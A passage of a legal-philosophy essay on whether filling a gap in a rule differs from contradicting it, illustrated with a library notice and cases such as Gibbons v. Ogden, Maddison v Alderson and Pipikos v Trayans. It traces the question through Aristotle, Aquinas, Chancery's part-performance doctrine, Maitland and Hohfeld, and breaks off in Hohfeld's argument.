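# Whether supplementing a rule can be kept distinct from contradicting it

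## What it means to fill a gap in a rule and what it means to contradict it

People who apply rules often face cases that the rules' writers did not foresee. This happens to judges applying statutes and to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) following instructions. They are usually said to fill a gap in the rule, adding to it without contradicting it. Whether this is possible is an old question in law and philosophy. If every addition changes what a rule requires, then anyone who supplements a rule also amends it, even if they don't say so.

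A notice on a library wall reads, "Library books must be returned within 14 days." One reader arrives on day 14 and finds the library closed. Another is in hospital on day 14. A third wants to return the book by post. The notice does not mention closing days, illness or the post.

Suppose the librarian adds a sentence: "A reader who cannot return a book on day 14 may return it on the first day he or she can." For the reader at the locked door, this looks like a harmless way to fill a gap, since the library itself shut the door and whoever wrote the notice presumably never meant to fine people for that. But it looks like a change to the rule when applied to the reader in hospital, who returned the book on day 40 even though the library was open when the 14 days ran out. The notice and the addition have the same wording in both cases, so nobody can tell by comparing them whether the librarian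 has filled a gap or contradicted the rule.

A rule is a general statement of what must, must not or may be done, such as a statute, a contract term or an instruction. Philosophers use the wider word "norm" for anything that requires, forbids or permits. A gap is a case that the rule, properly read, does not settle. A supplement is an added norm offered as settling cases the rule leaves open. Because this definition depends on how the norm is offered, a supplement can still turn out to contradict the rule.

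Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "properly read". A strict librarian could deny that the library's closure reveals a gap in the notice, because the reader had 14 days, could have come on day 13, and took a risk by waiting. Then the notice already makes the book late, and the added sentence reverses that answer. A generous librarian could read "within 14 days" as allowing for days when nobody can return a book, or could treat the notice as a defeasible rule, one that holds in ordinary cases but can give way to exceptions not listed in advance. Either way, the notice already excuses the reader, and the added sentence changes nothing. There is a gap to fill only on some reading between the strict and generous ones.

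### Three tests for contradiction

Under the compliance test, two norms contradict each other only if nobody could obey both. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, describes this as the test behind most philosophical work on the subject, including the earlier writings of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the test by pairing each norm with the sentence that would be true if the person obeyed it. "Smith, open the window" is paired with "Smith opens the window", and "Smith, do not open the window" with "Smith does not open the window". The norms conflict if and only if the two sentences cannot both be true. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a conflict has the form O(A) and O(not-A), where O(A) means that A is obligatory.

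The librarian's sentence passes the compliance test in both the hospital case and the closed-library case because it only permits something. A reader who brings the book back on day 10 obeys the notice without violating the addition. But any permission would pass, since nobody can disobey a permission. Even "Readers may keep books as long as they like" would pass, so the test fails to distinguish adding to a rule from repealing it.

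Hart saw the difficulty and replaced obedience with conformity, a looser idea that includes acting on a permission. A reader who uses the permission on day 40 cannot also have returned the book within 14 days, so the two norms now conflict. Hill objects that this change works only when somebody uses the permission, because a reader who ignores it conforms to both norms. International lawyers have the same problem. Vranes (2006) argues in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory* that the narrow definition prevailing in their field misses clashes between a permission and a requirement. The Lieber Institute's *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* quotes a much looser definition from a report of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, under which two norms conflict if they "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem". Under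 that definition, almost any useful addition to the library notice would conflict with it.

The result of the test also depends on when one applies it. The legal scholar Stephen Munzer, whose work Hill builds on, separates rules that conflict in themselves from rules that conflict on a particular occasion. Suppose the library has a second rule, "Nobody may enter on Sundays", and day 14 is a Sunday. A reader can obey both rules by returning the book on Saturday, but one who still has it on Sunday cannot. In *Daly v Liverpool* (1939), an English case, a bus driver had a duty to drive carefully and to keep to a timetable. These duties do not conflict in themselves, but the court found them incompatible on the facts of the case.

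The outcome test is far stricter, because it counts an addition as contradicting a rule if any case comes out differently with it than without it. The hospital reader's book is late without the librarian's sentence and not late with it, so the sentence contradicts the notice. The closed library is harder to classify. If the notice already made the book late, the addition contradicts the notice here too. If the notice left the case undecided, the addition changes it from undecided to not late, and anyone using the test has to decide whether that counts as coming out differently. If it does, every supplement that settles an undecided case is a contradiction. If it doesn't, one has to know where the gaps are before applying the test.

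Suppose that, for the reader with the parcel, the librarian adds that books may be sent back by post if they arrive by day 14. In ordinary English, a book that arrives by post on day 12 has been returned on time, so the addition states what the notice already allowed and doesn't change the outcome of any case. This would not be true if "returned" had always meant "handed over at the desk" in that library.

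Under the purpose test, an addition contradicts a rule if it defeats the rule's purpose. Say the notice exists to keep books moving between readers. Allowing a return on the next open day doesn't delay other readers, because nobody could have borrowed the book while the library was closed. Nor does allowing a return by parcel, if the parcel arrives on time. Whether giving the hospital reader extra time defeats the purpose is a matter of degree. Two extra days with no one waiting hardly matter, but a month with a queue of readers does. People can also disagree about the purpose. If the notice exists to discourage carelessness, excusing a reader who spent a month in hospital does not defeat it.

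| Case and addition | Compliance test | Outcome test | Purpose test (keeping books moving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library closed on day 14; book comes back on the next open day | No contradiction | Contradiction if the notice already made the book late; disputed if it gave no answer | No contradiction |
| Reader in hospital on day 14; book comes back after discharge | No contradiction | Contradiction | Depends on the delay and on who is waiting |
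| Book comes back by post, arriving by day 14 | No contradiction | No contradiction, unless "returned" meant "handed over at the desk" | No contradiction |

Hill prefers something close to the purpose test, on which norms conflict when one interferes with the intended functioning of another. One of his examples is *Gibbons v. Ogden*, a US Supreme Court case from 1824. New York had given Ogden a monopoly on steamboats in its waters, and Congress had licensed Gibbons to run steamboats in the coasting trade. Gibbons could have obeyed every law by staying out of New York, so there was no conflict under the compliance test. Chief Justice Marshall nevertheless held that the monopoly was invalid, because it deprived Gibbons of rights that Congress meant him to have. His ruling seems right, and it is hard to explain without referring to the purpose of the licence.

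Federal countries need an official answer to these questions because their national law overrides conflicting state law, and their courts do not rely on a single test. In Australia, a state law fails if nobody can obey both it and the national law, or if it "alters, impairs or detracts" from the national law's operation, according to the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *Navigating conflicting State and Commonwealth laws* (2020). *The Tests for Inconsistency under Section 109 of the Constitution* (Murray-Jones, 2025) attributes the second, wider test to the judge Owen Dixon. This test resembles the outcome test, but Australian judges do not apply it case by case as a strict outcome test would require. For example, in the High Court of Australia's *Jemena Asset Management (3) Pty Ltd & Ors v CoInvest Limited* (2011), federal instruments already required certain employers to grant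 and pay for long service leave. The state of Victoria added a scheme under which employers paid a charge into a fund, and construction workers drew benefits from it that they could carry from job to job. The companies owed money under the scheme that they would not otherwise have owed, but the court found no inconsistency because the federal instruments did not deal with portable benefits and the scheme did not undermine the duties they did impose.

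American courts use versions of both the compliance test and the purpose test. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023) explains that a state law gives way to a federal one if complying with both is impossible, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The Supreme Court has found compliance impossible even where a company could have obeyed both laws by taking its product off the market.

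Both countries also recognise national laws that exclude all additions, even compatible ones. Such a law works somewhat like a closure rule, a norm that decides every case the other rules leave open. Judges can disagree about whether a particular law is of this kind. After a woman died while boarding a hot air balloon in the Northern Territory, the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the territory's workplace safety law could apply alongside national aviation law. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office reports that the majority held that it could, while two judges thought the national law was generally meant to be complete.

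### Statutes, common law and equity

Much of the older argument about supplementing rules comes from England and uses some legal terms. A statute is law that a legislature enacts in fixed words. The common law is law that judges build up case by case, following earlier decisions. In medieval England the common-law courts heard only a limited set of standard claims, and a person whose grievance fitted none of them got no remedy. Such people petitioned the king, who began passing their petitions to his chief minister, the Lord Chancellor, and the Court of Chancery grew out of this practice. Equity is the body of doctrine that this court developed to relieve people from the strict application of law. In an older and wider sense that goes back to Aristotle, equity means correcting a law that goes wrong because it is general. In English law it means particular doctrines. The best known is the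 trust, in which one person owns property but must use it for another's benefit.

The two kinds of court operated separately for centuries, until Parliament brought them together in the Judicature Acts of the 1870s. Briggs (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes the Acts as intended to produce "a sort of merger". Before then, the courts faced the same problem as the library. If a person owed nothing at common law and the Chancellor ordered that person to pay, had the Chancellor added to the law or contradicted it?

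Chancery lawyers' standard answer was the maxim "equity follows the law", which in its general form means that equity takes the existing rules of law as given and builds on them. Swadling, in *The Mischief of Maxims*, traces it to a much narrower rule about inheritance that was clear and easy to apply: a beneficiary's interest under a trust passed to the next person in the same way as ordinary ownership. As a general maxim, Swadling argues, it makes no sense, because an equity that always followed the law would contain no trusts and nothing else of its own. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had already qualified it in 1930, writing that equity follows the law "but not slavishly nor always". The maxim has more force when the law is a statute. Better Chancery's *Maxims* (2013) quotes a Judge Griffith, who allowed that courts of equity might once have overridden established law but held that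 express rules, and valid statutes in particular, now bind them as much as any other court.

In 1994 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided a case about a roof by applying a related maxim, that equity supplements but does not contradict the common law. Walford House and Walford Cottage shared part of a roof. When a single owner split the properties in 1960, the owner of the house promised to keep the roof watertight. Both properties then changed hands, and the cottage's new owners sued over the state of the roof. At common law a contract binds only the people who made it. Equity had long enforced promises not to do something with land, such as build on it, against later buyers, but the Lords refused to do the same for a promise to repair. According to The Independent's report of the judgment, *Equity will not enforce positive covenant against successor* (1994), Lord Templeman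 reasoned that a buyer of restricted land never acquires the right to build, so equity takes nothing away by stopping the building, whereas making a buyer pay for repairs that someone else promised would flatly contradict the common law.

It is not clear that the distinction holds up. In both situations a buyer who promised nothing is bound by another person's promise, and Swadling, citing a critique by Simon Gardner, points out that it is hard to explain why enforcing the negative promise does not also break the maxim. The tests above do not help Lord Templeman much either. Both kinds of enforcement contradict the common law on the outcome test, and neither does on the compliance test, since no common law rule forbids a buyer to mend a roof.

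### What depends on the line

The distinction has practical consequences: the cottage owners lost their claim because the judges classed it as a contradiction rather than a supplement. It also affects who makes the rules. If the library's governing committee set the 14 days and the librarian only fills gaps, the committee is still in charge. If the librarian's additions contradict the notice, the librarian has taken over the committee's job without anyone agreeing to it. Contradicting the notice also harms people who relied on it. A reader who reserved the book and planned to collect it on day 15 could not have known that the librarian would later invent an extension.

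Justice Neil Gorsuch gave both reasons in his majority opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). He wrote that judges who add to old statutes from their own imaginations risk amending them outside the legislative process, and that they deny people the right to go on relying on the law's original meaning. The case concerned a 1964 ban on firing anyone "because of" sex. Employers who had fired gay and transgender workers argued that Congress would have mentioned such workers if it had meant to protect them. Over the dissent of three justices, the majority answered that firing someone for being gay or transgender necessarily involves that person's sex, and that the Court applies a broad rule when Congress lists no exceptions to it.

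Gorsuch's warning depends on judges being able to tell reading a text from adding to it. There are three arguments that no one can add to a rule without changing it. According to the argument from results, a supplement that makes any difference changes the outcome of some case, and a rule with different results is a different rule. According to the argument from silence, a rule already permits whatever it does not forbid, so there are no gaps and every supplement overturns an existing answer. According to the argument from exceptions, a general rule governs every case its words fit, so adding an unstated exception removes a case the rule had already decided.

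## Equity's claim to complete statutes without contradicting them, from Aristotle to the Statute of Frauds

The idea that a judge can complete a rule without going against it is much older than the Court of Chancery. Aristotle discussed it in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, he argued, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. So they lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker, because he thought human affairs vary too much for anyone to do better. When the general statement doesn't fit a case, he said, whoever decides it should say what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there, and would have put in the law if he had known. Aristotle compared such a decision to the lead ruler used by masons on Lesbos, which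 bent to follow the shape of the stone.

Aristotle called equity a correction of the law, which could mean an addition or a change. English translations suggest different readings. In one version of *Book 5*, the awkward case is "not covered" by the general statement, and the task is to "correct the omission". In another, headed *Of equity*, the case is "an exception to this rule" and equity is "an amendment of the law". Equity takes nothing away from the law if it fills a gap, but if the law covered the case wrongly, equity replaces an answer the law already gave.

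"Amendment" better fits the end of the chapter, where Aristotle describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. In that case, the law has already settled the matter. A creditor who forgives a debt still breaks no law, since nobody has to collect what he is owed. A judge who makes him forgive it goes further, but Aristotle discusses both without distinguishing them.

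Asking what the lawmaker would have said doesn't help much either. Suppose the library committee would have excused the reader in hospital if anyone had raised the matter. Then it would have written a different notice, but it didn't. Aristotle's better defence is that law is an imperfect attempt at absolute justice. *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* explains that he thought legal justice falls short of it. Equity can therefore improve on the law and still be just.

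In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas sharpened this defence in *Question 120* of part II-II of his *Summa Theologiae*. The law requires people to return what others have left with them for safekeeping. In his example, a man leaves his sword with someone, goes mad, and demands it back. Aquinas thought the holder should set aside the law's words, because the law aims at justice and the common good, and returning the sword would serve neither. He also quoted a Roman code for the stronger claim that a person who keeps to the letter of a law against its intention acts against the law.

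Aquinas's exception contradicts the law's words under the compliance test, because nobody can both hand the sword over and keep it, but it contradicts nothing under the purpose test. Aquinas saw that the answer depends on what counts as the law. He wrote that if the law includes the lawmaker's intention, equity is the most important part of legal justice, and if the law is only the letter, equity goes beyond it.

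Aquinas also had to answer an objection drawn from Augustine, who had written that judges may judge according to a law in force but may not judge the law itself. He replied that calling a law badly made is judging the law, whereas saying that its words should not apply to the case at hand is judging only that case. This is less convincing if the judge would do the same for every madman who asks for his sword back, since the judge then has a general exception in mind. But Aquinas let people depart from the letter on their own only in obvious cases, and required the ruler's decision in doubtful ones. The madman's sword is an obvious case, but most of the cases that reached Chancery were not.

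English judges described their own work more modestly. In *Dudley v Dudley* (1705), a baron's widow had won her common-law claim to dower, a widow's share of her husband's land for life. She could not enforce it because the family had placed the land under a 99-year lease held on trust. Chancery gave her a third of the profits that remained after certain annuities. In a much-quoted passage, the report of the case states that equity "does not destroy the law, nor create it, but assists it". This fairly describes the widow's case, since the common law already recognised her right. But the same passage also credits equity with moderating the law's "rigour, hardness and edge", and a judge can moderate a rule only by deciding some case more gently than the rule requires.

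### An unwritten sale of land

The Statute of Frauds was a harder test of equity's claim. Parliament passed it in 1677 to require signed writing for certain contracts. To show why, the New Zealand Law Commission quotes Chief Justice Matthew Hale, who complained in 1671 that two men could hardly talk together without somebody in a corner swearing that he had heard a promise. Section 4, which *The Equitable Doctrines of Estoppel and Part Performance* (Mulholland, 1989) sets out in full, covered several kinds of promise. Under it, nobody could bring an action "to charge any person" upon a contract for the sale of land unless that person, or an agent, had signed the agreement or a note of it.

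Chancery enforced some unwritten land contracts anyway, under a doctrine called part performance. Suppose a farmer agrees by word of mouth to sell a field for £200. Under the rules as judges had settled them by the late nineteenth century, the sale could go like this:

1. The farmer and the buyer shake hands. They have a contract, but neither has signed anything, so neither can sue on it. If the farmer changes his mind the next morning, the buyer cannot make him sell.
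2. The buyer pays £50. This doesn't help him, because money can change hands for many reasons that have nothing to do with land.
3. With the farmer's agreement, the buyer moves onto the field and builds a house. This does help him, because strangers do not usually live on other people's land without some agreement about it.
4. The farmer hears of a better price and sues to throw the buyer out. The buyer asks for specific performance, an order that the farmer carry out the contract. The farmer relies on the Statute.
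5. The court looks at the buyer's acts before it hears what anybody promised. The acts must point unequivocally to some contract of the general kind that he alleges. Only then does the court hear oral evidence of the terms, such as the price and the boundaries. It must also find that the agreement was complete and that the buyer did the acts under it.
6. The court orders the farmer to transfer the field and the buyer to pay the remaining £150.

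The buyer ends up with what he would have had if the farmer had signed.

Chancery began making such orders almost as soon as the Statute was in force. In *Potts v Turvin* (1681), Potts had transferred property to Turvin as security for a loan, on the oral understanding that Turvin would give it back once Potts repaid him. Potts repaid the loan, but Turvin refused to return the property and pleaded the Statute. Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to seal the deed. Nottingham had probably written the first draft of the Statute, and in another case he remarked that "it had its first rise from me". Aristotle's test is what the lawmaker would say if he were present, and the judge in this case was more or less that lawmaker.

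Nottingham's role in drafting the Statute doesn't prove much, though. Justice Edelman, in the High Court of Australia's *Pipikos v Trayans* (2018), noted that others changed his draft substantially, and in any case Parliament enacted it. Before 1677, Chancery was already willing to enforce informal agreements once one side had performed. Nottingham seems to have continued this practice as if the Statute did not concern it. Two of Edelman's colleagues, Justices Nettle and Gordon, suggested that the drafters may never have thought it did.

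Chancery in those years also made an exception for defendants who admitted the contract. On the purpose test, this exception is easier to defend than part performance, because perjury is not a concern when both sides agree on what they promised. Yet judges abandoned it and kept part performance, where the terms might still depend on one person's word against another's. In *Popham v Eyre* (1774), the Lord Chancellor said that enforcing a contract merely because the defendant had admitted it would amount to repealing the Statute. It is hard to believe that the Statute's purpose guided their choice, since the exception they kept carried the greater risk of perjury.

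### Lord Selborne's defence

By the nineteenth century judges could not comfortably treat Chancery as exempt from Acts of Parliament, and the old decisions needed a better explanation. The most influential one came in the House of Lords' 1883 decision in *Elizabeth Maddison v. John Alderson*. Maddison had been housekeeper for many years to Thomas Alderson, who owned a farm in Yorkshire. He fell behind with her wages. She said that he promised to leave her the farm for her lifetime if she stayed with him, and that she gave up thoughts of marrying. He signed a will to that effect in 1874, but nobody witnessed it properly, and after he died in 1877 his heir sued her for the title deeds. A jury accepted that his promise had induced her to stay.

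She lost because staying in a job, even without wages, does not point to a contract about the employer's land. She might have stayed in the hope that he would be generous. Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, said he was sorry for her and noted that she had lost her wages as well as the farm.

While rejecting her claim, he explained why other people's claims could succeed. The Statute doesn't void an unwritten land contract, but it bars any action to charge a person upon it. Once the parties have acted on the contract, the changes in their positions create separate claims of fairness, which he called equities. A buyer who has built on the land charges the seller upon these equities rather than upon the contract. The court looks at the contract only because it can't understand the parties' acts without it.

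Selborne imagined a sale complete except for the final deed, with the price paid, expensive buildings put up and tenants in occupation. A court must then either finish the sale or undo what the parties have done, which may be impossible or unjust. He thought Parliament had been concerned with the simple case where the claimant has only a contract. On this account, the Statute does not cover partly performed sales, and the doctrine supplements it. The legal historian F. W. Maitland later made a similar claim about almost all of equity.

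Selborne's explanation is doubtful as history. Mulholland points out that until *Leroux v Brown* (1852) lawyers had believed that an unwritten contract was void under the Statute, so the judges who built the doctrine can hardly have relied on its validity. Edelman cites the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, who found no early case in which a judge attached any significance to the words "action" and "charge". The explanation may still be a good one, but it has to be judged on its merits and not on what Nottingham and his successors had in mind.

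It does fairly well on the compliance test. The farmer can obey both the Statute and the court's order, because the Statute never forbade him to hand over the field. The court faces a conflict only if the buyer's suit is an action upon the contract, because it cannot both dismiss such a suit, as the Statute requires, and grant it. So the test supports Selborne if one accepts his description of the suit.

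Selborne's position fares much worse on the outcome test, because the doctrine makes the farmer lose a field he would otherwise keep. Selborne could reply that the Statute left this case undecided, so the court has not reversed any answer. But if the court were enforcing claims that arise from the buyer's acts, we would expect the remedy to fit those acts. Walter Ashburner, writing on equity in 1902, observed that a court could meet a claim for money spent on land by giving the claimant a lien, a charge on the land for the amount spent. Chancery instead enforced the whole contract, even for a buyer who had only taken possession and had lost nothing by it. Selborne's choice between undoing and completing is a real dilemma when there are buildings and tenants on the land, but hardly one when the buyer has only just moved in.

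The purpose test depends on which purpose one attributes to the Statute. If it was meant to stop people winning land by perjury, a house that the whole village can see is good evidence, and the doctrine of part performance does limited harm. Even so, the house shows only that there was some agreement. Sir Richard Arden, a senior Chancery judge, complained in 1798 that the terms still had to be proved by oral testimony, and he thought compensation would have been the proper remedy. If Parliament wanted people to put land contracts in writing so that everyone's rights would be clear, every order made under the doctrine weakens the incentive to do so. Four of the judges in *Pipikos* took a stricter view still, holding that the Statute's evident purpose was to prevent the enforcement of unwritten contracts, however clear the proof. On that view, visible acts do not in themselves justify enforcement,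 and the doctrine passes the test only if Selborne was right that the court isn't enforcing the contract.

Lord Blackburn sat in the same case as Selborne and also decided against Maddison, but he thought the doctrine altered the Statute. Earlier judges, in his view, had in effect added the words "or unless possession of the land shall be given and accepted" to section 4. He would have refused to add them if the question had been new. Because so many cases had followed the mistake, he accepted it as law but would not extend it.

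### Patton v M'Clure and Pipikos v Trayans

The question was still fairly new in Tennessee in 1828. The state had copied the English Statute in 1801, and its Supreme Court had to decide in *Patton v. M'Clure* whether the state had also adopted the English exceptions. In 1813 Searcy had agreed orally to buy ten feet of ground on the public square in Clarksville from his neighbour M'Clure. Searcy fenced the strip and built part of his house on it. He sold the house to Patton in 1817, and in 1820 M'Clure sued to get the ten feet back. The lower court gave the strip to Patton, but the Supreme Court reversed by two judges to one.

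Judge John Catron, who was in the majority, departed from a century and a half of English decisions. He said a court of equity had no power to relieve people against a statute "in any case". Tennessee's common-law judges had already held that where the legislature makes a general provision without exceptions, courts cannot add any, and he saw no reason why equity judges should have more freedom. He also denied that building a house could substitute for writing, because he considered it only circumstantial evidence of an oral contract, weaker than the testimony of a witness who had heard the promise.

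The evidence before Catron illustrated his point about perjury well. Some witnesses said that Searcy was to pay with part of another lot, and others said that he was to pay in money. The lower court had taken the land from M'Clure without ordering anyone to pay him. Catron said that a court that enforced such a bargain would be making the contract, not carrying it out.

The hardship to Searcy troubled Catron less, because Searcy knew that he had no title and had relied on M'Clure's honour. Catron accepted that if courts applied the Statute strictly, people would learn not to rely on unwritten land contracts, and nobody would be deceived. That may be true in the long run, but it does little to help someone who has already built a house. Judge Whyte agreed that part performance could not save the claim, but added that the facts might have justified relief if Patton had pleaded a different ground,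 that M'Clure had stood by and let the building go up.

Four years earlier, in *Cox v Cox*, Tennessee judges had made a good argument for the other side. They reasoned that the legislature knew the English decisions when it copied the English words, and must have meant to adopt both. If so, part performance did not contradict the Tennessee statute, even if it had contradicted the English one, because the legislature had adopted the exception along with the text. Catron answered that Tennessee judges should read the words as English judges ought to have read them.

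The Australian judges in *Pipikos* had no such freedom, and they agreed on the result but divided over Selborne's theory. Leon Pipikos said that in 2004 he and his brother George orally agreed that Leon would get a half-interest in land at Clark Road, north of Adelaide, which belonged to George's then wife, Velika Trayans. The price, he said, was $45,000, which he would pay mostly by covering the couple's share of the cost of another property. Leon and his wife paid the owners' entire contribution to that purchase, about $75,000. In 2009 Trayans signed a note acknowledging Leon's half share, but the trial judge treated this as an attempt to enforce the claim, not as performance of the agreement.

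All seven judges of the High Court rejected his appeal. The payment could have been a loan, or an uneven contribution to the brothers' joint business. Nobody had taken possession of Clark Road or done anything else to it because of the supposed sale. Leon's lawyers wanted the court to relax the requirement that acts point unequivocally to a contract of the kind alleged, and to ask only whether one party had let the other rely on the agreement. The four judges who wrote the main judgment replied that without this requirement the doctrine could not be reconciled with the statute, and the courts should discard it. They reasoned that a court can say it is completing a transaction, and not enforcing a bare promise, only when the acts themselves show an unfinished sale.

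Edelman agreed that Leon should lose but thought that the court enforces the contract, despite the statute. The order contains the terms the parties actually agreed, rather than terms that could be inferred from their acts. Early Chancery judges had also enforced contracts on a bare admission, when there were no acts to give rise to equities. A court that could not order specific performance might award damages instead, which makes sense only if the claimant had a contract to enforce. Edelman traced the doctrine to a seventeenth-century method of interpretation called the equity of the statute, under which judges could exclude a case that fell within a statute's words but outside the mischief it addressed. This is close to what Aquinas recommended for the sword. The method lost favour as lawyers came to accept that Parliament, not judges, makes the law.

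Edelman's account seems the better description of what courts do. The other judges explained well why a claimant needs strong acts before a court will listen to him, but they had more trouble explaining why he then gets everything in the contract. Nettle and Gordon, who agreed with the main judgment, conceded that Selborne's theory was open to this objection, and observed that some other equitable doctrines also give people what someone promised them.

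### What legislatures did next

Section 26(1) of South Australia's Law of Property Act 1936 repeats the old requirement of signed writing, but section 26(2) provides that the section does not affect the law relating to part performance. Whatever was true in 1681, a judge there who applies the doctrine today has the legislature's permission, so the dispute is less urgent.

The sentence is poor evidence about the earlier period. A legislature might include it to avoid doubt, believing that part performance had never conflicted with the Statute, or to keep the exception despite believing that the two did conflict. The permission also has limits. The main judgment in *Pipikos* noted that the High Court had approved Selborne's version of the doctrine in 1918 and 1922, before South Australia passed its Act, and concluded that the legislature had not left judges free to upset the balance Selborne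 had struck.

England took the opposite course after its judges loosened the doctrine of part performance. In *Steadman v Steadman* (1974), a divorced wife had agreed orally to give up her share of the family home for £1,500. Under the agreement, the husband paid £100 of the maintenance he owed and had his solicitor send her a deed, which she refused to sign. A majority of the House of Lords held that he had done enough to make the agreement enforceable, though their reasons differed and paying money had traditionally counted for little as part performance. The Law Commission's *Transfer of Land: Formalities for Contracts for Sale etc. of Land* (1987) recommended reform, which the High Court attributes partly to the confusion *Steadman* had caused.

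Under section 2 of the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, a contract for the sale of land "can only be made in writing". The old Statute barred an action on an unwritten contract, but the contract itself remained valid. Under the new wording, no contract exists without writing. This removes the premise of Selborne's argument, since nobody can partly perform a contract that doesn't exist.

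Catron had predicted that a stricter law from Parliament would not work, because no words could be plainer than the existing ones and English courts would construe their way around the new statute too. He was wrong about part performance, which a new statute ended in England in 1989. This could support Selborne, since if new words were enough to end the doctrine, perhaps the old ones had left room for it. But judges in 1989 deferred to Parliament far more than judges in 1681 had, so they might have obeyed the old words as well if they had been reading them for the first time.

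The Law Commission expected another equitable doctrine, proprietary estoppel, to deal with the worst cases. It can apply when an owner leads someone to expect an interest in land and lets that person act on the expectation to their detriment. This raised the old question again in a new form, whether estoppel could give people what section 2 denied them.

The issue reached the highest court, the House of Lords, in *Cobbe v Yeoman's Row Management Ltd* (2008). The company owned a block of flats. According to the Estates Gazette's *Cobbe v Yeoman's Row Management Ltd and another*, its director made an oral agreement in principle with a developer, who would get planning permission to replace the flats with six town houses and then buy the property. The developer got the permission, but the company backed out. The trial judge awarded him half of the resulting increase in the property's value,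 ruling that section 2 did not bar estoppel in an appropriate case.

The Lords rejected the estoppel. They held that Cobbe had no claim to the land, because he was an experienced developer who knew that he had no binding contract. He could recover only the reasonable value of his services, as Building Law Monthly's *The Limits of Proprietary Estoppel* reports. That award is easy to reconcile with section 2 on any of the tests, because paying Cobbe for his work does not require treating him as if he had bought the property.

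Lord Scott went further, reasoning that an owner who points out that an unwritten agreement is void is only asserting what the Act provides, so no estoppel should stop him. "Equity can surely not contradict the statute," he wrote. The Law Gazette called the remark incautious because he had not mentioned an earlier decision on the point, *Yaxley v Gotts*. Lord Scott offered it only as his present view and did not need it to decide the case. Lord Walker left the question open, but Dowden's *Taming the wild card* quotes his warning that estoppel is not "a sort of joker or wild card" for judges who dislike a litigant's conduct.

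A year later, in *Thorner v Major* (2009), the Lords awarded Thorner a farm where he had worked unpaid for nearly thirty years, because its owner, his cousin, had led him to expect to inherit it. Lord Neuberger thought section 2 had no bearing on the claim, since Thorner had never said he had a contract. Elizabeth Maddison had tried a similar argument in 1883, but Lord Selborne rejected it because estoppel then covered only statements about existing facts, not promises about the future. Claims like Thorner's don't contradict section 2, because they don't depend on a contract of sale. The harder claims come from people who tried to make a contract but failed to put it in writing, since a court that awarded them the land would be giving them what they were due to receive under the void contract.

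## Maitland and Hohfeld on whether an added duty contradicts a legal right

Maitland (1909) defended nearly the whole of equity much as Lord Selborne had defended a single doctrine. In his posthumously published Cambridge lectures, *Equity, also the Forms of Action at Common Law*, he argued that equity "had come not to destroy the law, but to fulfil it". People first had to obey every rule of the common law, and Chancery might then require something more of them. He admitted that there had been real conflicts, as when the common-law judge Edward Coke wanted to indict a man for seeking an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. But Maitland thought such conflicts belonged to the distant past, and that the two systems had worked in harmony for two centuries before the courts merged in 1875.

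Maitland's main example was the trust. Suppose a farmer transfers his land to a friend, Ward, as trustee, to hold for the benefit of the farmer's daughter Ruth, the beneficiary. Chancery accepted that Ward owned the land and added that he had to hold it for Ruth. Maitland complained that examination candidates sometimes described Ward as the owner at common law and Ruth as the owner in equity. If they were right, two courts of equal standing would be giving opposite answers to the same question, which he said would mean "civil war and utter anarchy".

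Maitland found support for this in the Judicature Act of 1873, which provided that equity should prevail wherever its rules were in "conflict or variance" with those of the common law. If the common law had made Ward the owner of the farm and equity had made Ruth the owner, the Act would have given Ruth the farm outright and abolished the trust, but it did neither. After thirty years, Maitland said that the clause had had almost no practical effect.

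This argument refutes the examination candidates but not a more careful critic, who can claim that Chancery took away some of the things Ward was free to do at common law without claiming that it made Ruth the owner. Before 1873, Chancery could threaten people with prison to stop them from using their legal rights. Equity therefore prevailed in practice long before Parliament said that it should, and the clause would have changed few results even if the two systems had conflicted constantly.

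Maitland also saw no contradiction between the remedies the two courts offered. If a seller broke a promise to sell a house, a common-law court could award damages, while Chancery could order him to complete the sale. Maitland thought a buyer could consistently be told that he could have damages but not the house, or the house but not damages. Damages without the house seems right, since a court can recognise a duty without enforcing it in every possible way. The house without damages is harder to accept where the common-law judges refuse damages because they think the seller owes the buyer nothing they can enforce, as with an unwritten sale of land, since Chancery's order then does more than add a remedy.

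Maitland described equity as an appendix or gloss to the common law, and argued that it could not exist alone. If Parliament had abolished equity, he thought, English law would have been unjust in places but workable, whereas abolishing the common law would have brought anarchy. Calling Ward a trustee of the farm is no use unless some court will treat him as its owner. This describes well how equity grew, but it doesn't settle whether equity contradicted anything, because an Act that amends another can't exist alone either, and it may still contradict the Act it amends.

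### Hohfeld's objection

The American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld thought Maitland's view was illogical. In *The relations between equity and law* (1913), he argued that law and equity conflicted on some points, though not all. According to Bordwell's *The Resurgence of Equity*, Hohfeld dismissed the claim that they never conflicted as a "venerable fiction".

Hohfeld's objection depends on how he defines duty and liberty. A duty is something a person ought or ought not to do, and it is owed to someone else, who has a matching claim. *Hohfeld on Rights*, an extract from his writings, gives an example in which X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, so Y owes X a duty to stay off. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. X's liberty to walk on the land means that X has no duty to stay off it. A liberty to enter is therefore the opposite of a duty to stay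 out, but it is compatible with a duty to enter.

From these definitions, one can derive the objection in a few steps:

1. At common law, a person is at liberty to do X. By definition, he has no duty to refrain from X.
2. Chancery holds that he has a duty to refrain from X.
3. A person cannot both have and lack the same duty, so the two positions are opposites. In deontic logic, with O for "obligatory", the liberty is not-O(not-X) and the duty is O(not-X).
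4. Chancery can enforce the duty, so the person has lost the liberty. To that extent, the equitable rule has repealed the legal one.

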